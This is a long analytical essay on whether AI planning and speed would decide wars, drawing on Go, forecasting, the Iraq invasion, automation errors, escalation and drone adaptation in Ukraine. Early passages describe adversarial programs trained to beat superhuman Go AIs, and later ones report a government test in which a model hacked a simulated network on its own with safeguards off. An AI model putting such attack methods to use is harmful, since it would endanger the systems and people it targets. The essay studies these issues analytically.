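Go, a board game in which players surround territory and each other's stones, shows that a planner can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a simple trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surround the ring. KataGo judged the ring safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won 97 percent of its games, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers then learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

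Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Practising on hand-made examples of the trap, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, stopped the original attacker completely. After a little more training, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 percent of its games again.
- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve worked better. A fresh attacker still won 81 percent of games when the defender searched briefly before each move, but only 4 percent when it searched eight times as much. The attacker from the last round won 42 percent even against a very deep search.
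- A Go program built on a different type of neural network lost 78 percent of its games to an adjusted version of the old attack.

The defences therefore made attacks harder to find without making the programs safe. Most of the successful attacks still used some version of the ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a related weakness in programs that learn simple card games by playing against themselves. The programs did badly when an opponent could remove a few important options, and further training didn't help. Armies remove each other's options all the time, for instance by blowing up bridges. However, the programs in that study were tiny compared with a modern language model.

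How much this matters in war depends on whether the enemy can practise against the planner. Each Go attacker needed a copy of its target to play against. An AI military planner that stayed secret and changed often would be much harder to study, and an enemy might get only a few chances in battle to look for its blind spot. But the US Department of War wants to deploy the newest commercial models soon after their release, and a rival can practise against a public model as often as it likes.

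### Judgement and the open world

Games and simulators have fixed rules, so results from the real world deserve extra weight. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions about future events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared ten professionals with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and AI systems.

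Machines can evidently weigh messy evidence about the real world about as well as very good humans, but that is not superhuman, and planning a war is harder than forecasting. An enemy tries to fool the planner, while nobody in the Metaculus contests was trying to fool the forecasters in particular. A planner also has to predict how the enemy would respond to an attack in the north and to one in the south. Only one of those attacks will happen, so nobody learns whether the other prediction was right, and neither people nor machines can practise on it as forecasters practise on elections.

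Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheap machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable and creates more occasions for it. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a truck under some trees is carrying missiles. Judgement means deciding what matters, including whether destroying the truck is worth the risk to the village next to it. Their argument draws on the economic principle that when one of two things people use together gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. They expect AI to do well where data are good and goals are easy to state, as in much of logistics, and badly in command, where data are poor and goals conflict. They also doubted the significance of a 2020 contest in which a program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, because a simple threat had fooled a program used to more complicated ones.

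Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgement fitted the AI of 2022 better than it fits today's. A general-purpose model can list the conflicting goals, ask a commander which ones matter most, and predict what that commander would choose in a case nobody has discussed. In DASH 3, where the problems were unfamiliar by design, the best machine had an advantage over the people. So poor data and novelty make human judgement less necessary than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected. Their argument is much stronger on the choice of goals. A planner that was very good at killing enemy soldiers would have pursued McNamara's mistaken goal more efficiently. Even in Lacey's forecast, officers exercise a great deal of judgement when they write out the commander's intent at length beforehand.

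Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that machine learning can't command at all, however much data and computing power it gets. They say machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from many past cases, whereas war requires abduction, which reasons from incomplete evidence to the most likely explanation. A patrol uses abduction when it finds a market closed and suspects that someone has warned the traders of an ambush.

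A programmer who works out from one strange error message what has gone wrong inside a large program is reasoning by abduction, and in 2026 the best models routinely do this unaided. Hunter and Bowen aimed their argument at narrow systems and wrote in a note that general AI existed only in science fiction. Their claim that more data and computing power wouldn't help now looks wrong.

The objection to comparing war with games is stronger. Go programs became superhuman by playing themselves, which works because every practice game is a real game of Go, whereas a simulated war only approximates a real one. Recent successes in mathematics don't remove this difficulty, because a computer can check whether a model's proof is correct, but the only full test of a campaign plan is to carry it out. Machines should therefore outperform human staffs most on the parts of a plan that are tested quickly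 and often in practice, such as routing aircraft or moving fuel. It is much less clear how they would become far better than humans at predicting when an enemy government will give up.

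## What machine speed could add

A machine that planned no better than a good human staff could still be valuable if it finished in seconds. The idea that the quicker side wins comes mainly from John Boyd, the American theorist who wanted commanders to increase the enemy's friction.

Boyd, a former fighter pilot, began with a puzzle from the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86 and turn more tightly at high altitude, yet by American counts the F-86s shot down several MiGs for each F-86 lost. Boyd credited the F-86's bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him change manoeuvres sooner. After a few changes, the MiG pilot was reacting to something the F-86 was no longer doing. The Americans were also better trained than most of the pilots they met, so the case doesn't show whether quickness or skill mattered more.

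Boyd later extended the idea to whole armies. In his OODA loop, each side observes what is happening, orients itself (interprets what it sees using its experience and expectations), decides, acts, and starts again. If one side goes through the loop faster, the other's orders fit a situation that no longer exists. Each late response makes the next one worse, until commanders stop trusting their reports and their units stop working together. Boyd thought orientation mattered most, so a side that moves through the loop quickly with a wrong picture of the enemy gains little.

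The German invasion of France in 1940 fits the theory well. German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on the afternoon of 13 May. The French had tanks nearby for a counterattack but didn't launch it until the next morning. By then German tanks had also crossed, and they beat it back.

People who now talk of war at machine speed are applying Boyd's theory with the human removed from most of the loop. By Lacey's figures, targeting with Smart Maven and Claude sped up fivefold and then tenfold, a fiftyfold gain overall. In Small Wars Journal he also cites reports that early in the Gaza war an Israeli system called Lavender found targets so quickly that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each.

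### The share of time spent deciding

A fiftyfold gain in targeting doesn't make a war fifty times faster, because people also have to drive, load, dig and fight. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem. Suppose an operation takes a time *T*, a share *p* of it goes to deciding, and AI makes that part *k* times faster. Everything else still takes (1 − *p*) × *T*, and deciding now takes *p* × *T*/*k*, so the whole operation speeds up by

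1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

The shares in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Share of time spent deciding | Deciding 10 times faster | Deciding 100 times faster | Instant decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| One half | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
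| Ninety-nine hundredths | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If a 30-day offensive includes 10 days of deciding, instant decisions would still leave 20 days. Suppose an artillery strike takes 20 minutes, with 18 spent identifying the target and getting approval and 2 spent on aiming and the shell's flight. Deciding 100 times faster cuts the total to just over 2 minutes. If the enemy crew moves its gun five minutes after firing, a strike that used to hit an empty field now hits the gun. The value of speed therefore depends heavily on thresholds like this one, since a strike cut from 20 minutes to 8 would still miss.

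The formula can overstate the gain from faster decisions because staffs often plan the next move while their units carry out the last one. If the plan would already be ready before the units need it, faster planning saves no time.

It can also understate the gain when each level of command waits for the one above. Under a US Army rule of thumb, a commander uses a third of the available time and leaves two thirds to subordinates. If a brigade, a battalion and a company each take a third of the time left when the order reaches them, the soldiers get 8/27 of the original time, or about 30 percent, to prepare. Software that planned for all three levels at once could let the attack start in less than a third of the time. Good staffs already get part of this gain by planning at several levels in parallel, and preparation is only one part of an operation.

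### From convoys to computer networks

Armoured advances and supply are at the slow end of the scale. A cargo ship at 20 knots needs more than 12 days to cover 6,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from California to Taiwan, no matter how quickly it is ordered to sail.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq took about three weeks to capture Baghdad. According to *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (Perry, Darilek and colleagues, 2015), the American army advanced rapidly for the first week but spent 26 to 31 March consolidating. A sandstorm had badly hampered its helicopters, and airborne troops had to take over the fighting around two towns on the way before the main armoured division could assemble to attack the capital. Faster staff work might have brought the airborne troops forward a little sooner, but the storm would still have hampered the helicopters.

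A failed helicopter raid during the same advance shows how physical delay and slow coordination can combine. On the night of 23 March, an American regiment set out to attack a Republican Guard division near Karbala, hurrying to strike before the sandstorm. Less than half of its refuelling and rearming equipment had reached the starting point, so the helicopters left hours late. Missiles were supposed to suppress the Iraqi defences 30 minutes before the helicopters arrived, but they landed about two hours before, and nobody told the supporting fighters about the change. Ground fire brought down one helicopter, and most of the others returned with 15 to 20 holes each. An AI system could have rescheduled the missiles and warned the fighters in seconds, but the helicopters would still have had to wait for fuel. Perry and colleagues doubt that even a perfectly timed barrage would have helped much,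 because so many Iraqis were firing small weapons from houses, cars and trees.

Missile defence is one of the fastest parts of combat. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves comes over a ship's horizon at about 25 to 30 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound then takes about a minute and a half to arrive, and the fastest ones take about half a minute. Navies therefore automated much of missile defence decades ago. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at a missile by itself. AI may be better at choosing which of many incoming missiles to shoot at, but existing automation already provides much of the gain in speed.

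Electronic warfare has more left to gain from machine speed. Jamming and deception have to suit the signal they target. When an enemy radar used an unfamiliar signal, engineers traditionally recorded it, studied it in a laboratory and sent out a countermeasure weeks or months later. Radio waves arrive almost instantly, so nearly all the delay came from analysis, and software that did the analysis aboard an aircraft might cut the delay to seconds.

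The best evidence on cyber operations comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

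At those prices, 100 such attacks at once would cost about $17,000. Human hackers would find it hard to match that scale and speed, because there are few experts at this level and each can work on only a few networks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network during the tests and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. An alert team could notice an intruder and disconnect machines within fifteen hours, and it could have AI tools of its own. The tests are strong evidence that AI has made attacks much faster and cheaper, but they don't show how much faster an attacker would be than a defender. Attackers can also break into a network months before a war and wait, in which case speed helps the defender more than the attacker once the attack begins.

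### Relative tempo

Boyd's followers can answer that the formula measures the wrong thing, because a commander only needs to act before the enemy can respond, not finish an operation ten times sooner. On this view, an army that moves 1.5 times as fast as its opponent completes three decision loops for every two of the enemy's, and the enemy falls further behind with each loop.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the slower side's orders go out of date quickly. An order to counterattack a column at a crossroads is useless once the column has left, but an order to hold a bridge, or to blow it up when the first tank appears, can stay useful for weeks. A defender who has prepared well needs to make few new decisions during the battle, so a faster attacker has less to disrupt. How often real defenders are in that position is a historical question. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a useful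 test because many American leaders credited its speed for their low casualties.

The Americans were much faster than the Iraqis and had far better communications and sensors. In a 2007 study, Biddle used 176 interviews with participants on both sides to check whether speed had worked as its advocates thought. If it had, Iraqi commanders would have lost track of the advance and sent their forces too late or to the wrong places.

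After the invasion began, the Iraqis responded, though incompletely and with poor coordination. They moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions across the American line of advance, and units were in position one to two days before contact. They didn't need advanced equipment. Observers in civilian clothes walked up to American columns, counted the vehicles and went home, and couriers or mobile phones carried the essential information to Baghdad. Geography limited the routes the attackers could take, since they had to reach Baghdad and needed the bridges on the way. On the night of the helicopter raid, the lights in several towns went out for a few seconds as the helicopters approached, apparently as a warning.

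Good positions did the Iraqi tank crews little good. At a site the Americans called Objective Montgomery, a Republican Guard battalion with 20 T-72 tanks had been in prepared positions for a day when an American unit with 7 tanks and 6 Bradleys arrived. The Iraqi tanks fired at least 16 rounds at the sides of the American vehicles, some from only 800 to 1,000 metres, and all missed. Many Iraqi soldiers had fired few or no live rounds in the year before the war. The Americans destroyed the battalion, as they had destroyed the poorly placed Iraqi tanks at 73 Easting.

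Biddle reached a similar conclusion about why the Iraqis did not destroy more bridges, oil wells and ports. They had made little effort to prepare most of them for demolition, although advocates of speed argued that the Americans had arrived before the defenders could destroy them. A local commander could have destroyed a prepared bridge in seconds, faster than any attacker could advance. In the cities, Iraqi militiamen charged American tanks in the open when they could have stayed inside buildings. In mock urban combat, Marine infantry took about 100 casualties to defeat 160 defenders.

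Biddle concluded that speed explained less of the low coalition casualties than precise American weapons and Iraqi incompetence did, and that casualties might not have been so low without the Iraqi weaknesses. Speed may also have done harm. On 23 March, an American maintenance company took a wrong turn into the city of Nasiriyah, where Iraqi fighters ambushed it. Biddle suggests that the rapid pace had left tired drivers too little time to plan their route, and that the apparent victory encouraged Iraqi troops who had been about to desert to stay and fight.

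### The case for speed in Iraq

Many American officers who fought there disagree. In his 2007 RAND study of the collapse of Iraqi resistance, Stephen Hosmer quotes Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, as saying "Fast is more lethal than slower." Colonel David Perkins, whose brigade attacked parts of two Republican Guard brigades from behind on 4 April, thought the enemy commander had become paralysed. Most of the Iraqi vehicles faced south, and his troops came from the north. An Iraqi general who helped defend Baghdad gave the same account, saying that nobody understood what was happening until it was too late.

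In his memoir *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise*, published by RealClearHistory, a platoon leader credits the capture of Baghdad's airport to "tempo" and writes, in Boyd's terms, that his unit broke the enemy's OODA loop. His account of Objective Peach, the Euphrates bridge that Marcone's battalion took, is a better case for speed than the airport, because the Americans crossed the bridge before the Iraqis could demolish it.

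Hosmer's interviews also suggest that speed affected morale far from the fighting. An army unit in Amarah, in the south-east, began to fall apart on 3 April when its soldiers heard that the Americans had reached Baghdad. A special forces company sent to defend the capital shrank from 131 men to 10 in three days.

These accounts show that an army can be in the enemy's path and still not be ready to fight, which weakens Biddle's evidence from troop movements but doesn't overturn his conclusion. Units had been losing soldiers to desertion before any American came near them. Hosmer lists speed as part of one of four causes, the other three being Saddam Hussein's misjudgements, poor Iraqi strategy and low morale, and he warns against drawing general lessons from so weak an enemy. Saddam had barred his best troops from Baghdad for fear of a coup, which kept them out of the terrain that would have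 suited them best. Commanders on both sides also have reasons to prefer an explanation based on American speed, since the Americans can take credit for it and the Iraqis can blame it for their defeat.

Speed seems to have worked in Iraq much as better weapons did in 1991, by exploiting the weaknesses of an army that was badly trained, badly led and unwilling to fight. France had a far stronger army in 1940, but its command was also slow and centralised. A faster attacker would have much less to exploit against a competent defender who wires bridges for demolition, fights from inside cities and lets local officers act without asking.

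The American officers also decided quickly without AI. For the march on the airport, the platoon leader's captain gave his orders from a map fixed to a cardboard box, with no time for rehearsals. Software couldn't have shortened that briefing much. It might have helped later that night, when a wall on the airport's perimeter held up the company in the dark and the captain had to get out and look for a way through on foot, though a small drone would probably have helped more than a faster planner.

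The invasion provides little evidence about cyberattacks or missile defence, where neither side has to wait for lorries to bring supplies. It also does not rule out that an AI could have a larger effect on land if it controlled thousands of drones that each chose their own targets. Decision-making would account for a much larger share of the delays in such a force because the drones would need no briefings or sleep, though they would still need batteries, launch crews and places to land.

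### Errors that repeat quickly

Acting quickly can also cause mistakes. During the fighting at Nasiriyah, an American air controller cleared two aircraft to attack north of a canal without first checking with his battalion commander, which the rules required him to do. His radio links were poor, and he believed lives depended on acting fast. An American company was already north of the canal, and the aircraft attacked it repeatedly. The company lost 18 men that day, although investigators couldn't separate those killed by the aircraft from those killed by the Iraqis.

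Automated systems made errors in the same campaign. American Patriot missile batteries, which are largely automated because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The computer had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to question it.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people who work with AI start to defer to it and lose the practice their own judgement depends on, so it isn't a neutral way of making commanders faster. Mackiewicz (2026) adds in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that AI can invent facts and misidentify targets when commanders have least time to catch the errors. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting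 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the same concern about American targeting at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, months after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A more accurate system can still do more damage because it approves more targets. Suppose a human staff approves 50 targets a day and gets 4 percent wrong, which makes 2 mistakes a day. A system that approves 1,000 a day and gets 1 percent wrong makes 10. If the errors share a cause, such as an outdated database, and nobody notices for two days, the staff will have made 4 mistakes and the system 20.

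Speed can also allow more checking, however. The controller at Nasiriyah skipped a check because he thought he didn't have time for it. Software with reliable reports of friendly positions could do the same check in under a second. An hour of human review would add only about 0.2 percent to the length of a 20-day offensive, so Lacey's prediction that any force with humans in the loop will lose is implausible for such slow operations. But two minutes of review would double the length of a two-minute strike and make missile defence impossible. A military could therefore keep people in charge of most large decisions and lose very little speed.

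### Escalation before anyone can intervene

The more serious danger is that two automated forces react to each other. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour, partly because trading programs were responding to one another's sales. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, has warned of a similar "flash war". Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast and cancel trades afterwards, but hostile states have no shared authority to pause the fighting, and missile strikes cannot be undone.

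One side's software might classify a jammed radar as the start of an attack and strike the jammer, and the other side's software might respond by attacking the launchers. Both systems could follow their instructions exactly, and the two governments might learn of the first exchange only after the third. Each government has a reason to delegate such decisions to software because it fears that the other already has, and neither can easily inspect the other's code to find out.

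There is little direct evidence. In a 2020 RAND wargame on a future crisis in East Asia, Yuna Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. But it was a single game, with human players imagining how such systems would behave. A government that feared this outcome could require its software to get permission before firing, at least when it isn't defending its own ships and aircraft.

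A few minutes of human thought have mattered most in decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five and reported a false alarm. He was right, and the cause was probably sunlight reflecting off clouds. A very fast conventional attack would leave the other side less time for that kind of judgement. A government that expected to lose its communications within hours might let its commanders launch without further orders, or threaten to use its missiles while it still could. The attacker's speed would then have made retaliation more likely, even though a decisive advantage depends on preventing it.

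## How opponents adapt

An army that plans better and acts faster should win its first battles, but its enemy learns from them, as the Germans did after the British tank attack at Cambrai. Scharre (2015) told the US Senate in *Future of Warfare* that militaries compete in a cycle of innovations, countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. He added that an innovation occasionally changes the rules of warfare altogether, as the forecasters expect AI to do.

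### Deadlier weapons, lower losses

Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and military historian, compared weapons and casualties over several centuries. Weapons have become far deadlier, especially since the mid-nineteenth century. Yet since about 1600 the share of an army lost on an average day of battle has mostly fallen, with some exceptions in the nineteenth century. The Dupuy Institute traces the finding to a 1964 study for the US Army, which Dupuy summarised in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980).

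He explained it mainly by dispersion. A shell that covers ten times the area kills no more soldiers than the old one if they are spread ten times as thinly. Vandenbroeck's *The Ukraine Trenches*, a paraphrase of a 2023 article by Biddle, puts the density of nineteenth-century armies in battle at roughly 2,500 to 25,000 soldiers per square mile. That density had fallen about tenfold by 1918 and another tenfold by 1945. In the text's example of an infantry company, a single volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out 100 soldiers massed on a 200-yard front, but might hit fewer than ten if they spread over an area 1,000 yards wide and 200 yards deep.

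Dupuy's measure doesn't account for battles becoming longer. Christopher Lawrence, who now heads the institute, describes battles before 1815 as short, with high losses per day, and battles since 1937 as long, with continuous fronts and low losses per day. An army that loses 1 percent of its strength every day for a month loses more in total than one that loses 15 percent in an afternoon. The trend is good evidence that soldiers make themselves harder to hit, but it doesn't show that total losses in war have fallen.

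Dupuy also found some support for the forecasters. He counted only six cases, from Alexander the Great to the German blitzkrieg of 1940, in which one side's weapons and tactics fitted together so well that it won decisively with light losses. He thought these armies succeeded more by working out how to use a weapon than by inventing it. But the advantage didn't last. German methods beat France in six weeks in 1940. Three years later, at Kursk, a Soviet army that had prepared its defences in depth stopped the Germans, who lost more than 160,000 men and 700 armoured vehicles.

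### Biddle's case from Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many observers concluded that drones and precision weapons had made tanks obsolete and large attacks impractical. Biddle disagreed in his 2023 Foreign Affairs article *Back in the Trenches*. He wrote in a summary for Military Times that the tools are sometimes new but the results mostly aren't. He compared each side's losses with what it had at the start of the period.

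| Force and period | Tanks lost | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, from February 2022 | 50–96% | About 4% |
| Ukraine, from February 2022 | At least 51% | More than a third |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% | 251% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% | 146% (first half of the year) |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% | 77% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% | 66% |

The tank figures for the current war cover its first 350 days, and the aircraft figures cover almost a year and a half. The range for Russian tank losses is wide because the low figure counts only losses confirmed by photographs, while the high figure is Ukraine's claim. Biddle also cited Amiens in 1918, where Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days. Few people thought the tank or the aeroplane was obsolete in 1918 or 1944.

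Critics objected that most of the British tanks at Amiens had broken down, got stuck or exhausted their crews. About 414 went into action on 8 August and six were still fit to fight on the 12th, but German guns had destroyed only a minority of the rest. Amiens is therefore better evidence about the engines of 1918 than about the deadliness of anti-tank weapons. This objection applies less to the comparison with 1943 and 1944, but Germany built thousands of tanks in those years, so it had many more to lose than it owned in January.

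Loss rates also don't measure what a weapon stops the enemy from doing. Russia has lost few aircraft partly because its pilots rarely flew over Ukrainian territory after the first weeks of the invasion, which protected the aircraft but made them much less useful.

Biddle's artillery figures are harder to dismiss. He estimated that Ukrainian gunners, helped by drones, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred shells in the war's first year, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He called this a steady continuation of an old trend, but his estimate is more than double the Second World War rate, and it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties.

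He wrote before small attack drones had become the main weapon on either side, so his numbers can't settle what has happened since.

### Jammers, new frequencies and cables

In 2022, Ukraine had seven drone companies, which made about 5,000 drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October, the defence ministry said deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times the level of the same period in 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

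These drones have changed in response to several rounds of countermeasures. In 2023 most of them were controlled on two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, and Russian troops jammed those. By 2025 Ukrainian pilots were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. Early drones also sent back analogue video, so an enemy soldier with a receiver could watch it and see which target the pilot had chosen. Digital links that hop between frequencies have mostly prevented this.

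Russia then fielded large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable adds weight and limits range, but it leaves no radio link to jam. In early 2025 these drones helped Russia cut the road supplying Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine lost most of the territory it held there that March. Ukrainian makers copied the idea. Both armies now hang nets over their roads and shoot at drones with shotguns or ram them with other drones, which stops some of them but not all.

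AI provides another way past jamming. Many Ukrainian drones carry software that locks on to a target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres if the pilot loses contact. Long-range drones can navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. So far this kind of AI has mostly restored abilities that jammers had taken away.

### A front that barely moves

By late 2026 neither army was moving the front much. In October Russia took about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the fighting (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, 2026). Estimates for November disagree on whether Russia gained or lost ground. The institute found a Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, *Putin’s Army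 Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, 2026), while Black Bird Group's analysts found a loss of 88, and a loss of 257 over three months (Kostenko, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, 2026). That three-month loss is only about 0.2 percent of the land Russia holds. In the first month of the invasion, Russia took more than 100,000 square kilometres.

Those who see drones as an evolution in warfare can point to that map. Mandle (2026) argues in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* that drones have not changed strategic outcomes, since Russia soon built its own and both armies are still short of soldiers. He cites reports that first-person-view drones destroyed only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and that mines or missiles had already stopped most of those. That figure looks out of date. Kasapoğlu writes in *Ukraine’s Drone War* that drones accounted for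 60 to 70 percent of damaged vehicles by early 2025, and for 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides that year. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of all battlefield strikes at 95 percent in September 2026.

Kasapoğlu, on the other side of the debate, describes a strip about 20 miles deep in which Ukrainian drones attack anything that moves and ground robots do 90 percent of the work in the most dangerous sectors. He reports that Ukrainian units captured a Russian position in April 2026 without exposing any infantry. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, goes further in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* and calls AI and drones "the largest revolution in military affairs in history".

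The two camps mostly agree on the facts, but one looks at what kills soldiers and the other at whether either side is winning. When both armies adopt a revolutionary weapon within a few months of each other, they can easily end up in a stalemate. The lack of movement on the map is therefore weak evidence that drones matter little, and much better evidence that neither side has kept a lead in them for long.

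Cheap drones have weakened one part of Biddle's theory. He argued in 2023 that dispersion protects soldiers partly because nobody would spend a $100,000 guided shell on two men in a foxhole, but a drone that costs a few hundred dollars is worth using on one man. Russian infantry have responded by spreading out still further, and now often creep forward in groups of two to five. Enough of them survive to hold a line or slip past one, but such small groups can't push through a gap and keep going. The modern system still gives soldiers some protection, but using it to take territory has become very hard.

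Drones make attacking harder, but not impossible. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades took roughly 1,000 square kilometres of the Kursk region in about two weeks, against a thinly held border and under a sky already full of drones. Biddle's theory predicts such gains against thin defences. Drones may also owe some of their success to unusual conditions. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, argues in Foreign Affairs that cheap drones do well in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and neither has managed a large armoured offensive since mid-2023. But drones may have helped cause the failure of those offensives as well as benefited from it.

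Ukraine's clearest lasting success came at sea. Its explosive drone boats first attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in October 2022, and by 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged about 30 percent of Russia's naval forces in the Black Sea. Russia moved most of its larger ships east, out of easy reach, but from there they could no longer blockade Ukrainian ports, and grain exports resumed. An opponent can therefore adapt well enough to survive and still lose what it was fighting for. This is probably more likely at sea, where ships have no cover and can avoid attack only by moving farther away.

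### An enemy that adapts before the war

Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in the summer of 2002, suggests that a weaker side can adapt before the first battle. The exercise cost about $250 million and combined real troops with computer simulation. The American side, Blue, had databases and sensors that were supposed to let it understand its enemy better than the enemy understood itself. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, an unnamed state on the Persian Gulf.

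Van Riper expected Blue to destroy or tap his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger and had his aircraft take off on light signals instead of radio. When Blue's fleet entered the Gulf and sent him an ultimatum, he attacked with missiles, aircraft and small boats all at once, more than the ships' defences could handle. In the simulation, 16 American warships were sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated them and carried on under rules that restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander in protest.

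The result probably exaggerates what such a state could do. Micah Zenko's account of the exercise in *Red Team* (2015) describes constraints that kept the fleet closer to shore than a real commander might have taken it. In a real war, the United States would also have had more ships and a strong motive to use them. The organisers had a decent reason to restart the exercise, since thousands of real troops were waiting to train.

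Still, Van Riper had adapted before the fighting began, because everybody knew how the United States liked to fight. An AI planner that tried thousands of enemy moves might have anticipated a first strike from small boats, but one like the Swedish planner, whose simulated enemy never leaves its roads, would not have. The weaker side can prepare couriers and decoys against a general method that it knows about, such as attacks on headquarters, but it can't prepare a specific answer to a weapon it has never heard of.

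### Windows and campaigns

A new method can decide a war only if it wins it before opponents adapt. Nobody has systematically measured how long adaptation takes, but the table gives rough times for some well-documented cases.

| Method | First use | Time until an effective answer |
|---|---|---|
| British massed tanks | 1917 | About 39 weeks |
| Foil strips that blinded German radar | 1943 | About six months |
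| GPS-guided HIMARS rockets in Ukraine | 2022 | Less than a year |
| GPS-guided Excalibur shells in Ukraine | 2022 | Six weeks to several months |
| Fibre-optic drones | 2024 | Nobody could jam them by mid-2026 |

The six-week figure for Excalibur comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He told a congressional committee in March 2024 that the shells' hit rate had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent in that time. Ukrainian assessments that the Washington Post later obtained suggest a slower fall. Patt also said that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before its users had to reprogram or replace it. None of these countermeasures was complete, and tanks were still useful to the Allies at Amiens.

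Short campaigns fit inside nearly all of these windows. Germany beat France in six weeks, the Coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six, and American troops reached Baghdad in three. The war between Germany and the Soviet Union lasted almost four years, and the one in Ukraine has lasted nearly five. But campaign length depends partly on adaptation. The short wars were short largely because the losers were weak, badly deployed or unwilling to fight. An army that can hold out for two or three months gets a chance to adapt, and the war becomes a long one.

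If the war lasts, the leader needs a supply of new methods. Suppose each one works for *W* weeks and the leader brings in a new one every *I* weeks. The leader then has an advantage for *W*/*I* of the time, or all of the time if *W* is at least *I*. If each method works for six weeks and a new one arrives every six months, that is a little under a quarter of the time. If AI made the leader invent three times as fast and the rival respond three times as fast, that share would stay the same. AI would help one side only if it sped up that side more than the other.

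Within a single campaign, AI on both sides would probably help the responder more. Suppose an attacker needs 42 days to win and spends a third of them on decisions. The defender also needs 42 days to counter the attack, 30 for analysis and 12 for moving and retuning equipment, so the attacker just finishes in time. If AI makes all the thinking ten times faster, the campaign still takes 29 days because troops and supplies have to travel, but the defender's counter is ready after 15.

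If only the attacker has AI, the campaign takes 29 days and the rival's response still takes 42. These numbers are invented, and AI would speed up a response that needs new factories much less than one that needs new software. Still, the forecast for a land war depends heavily on how long the rival lacks comparable AI.

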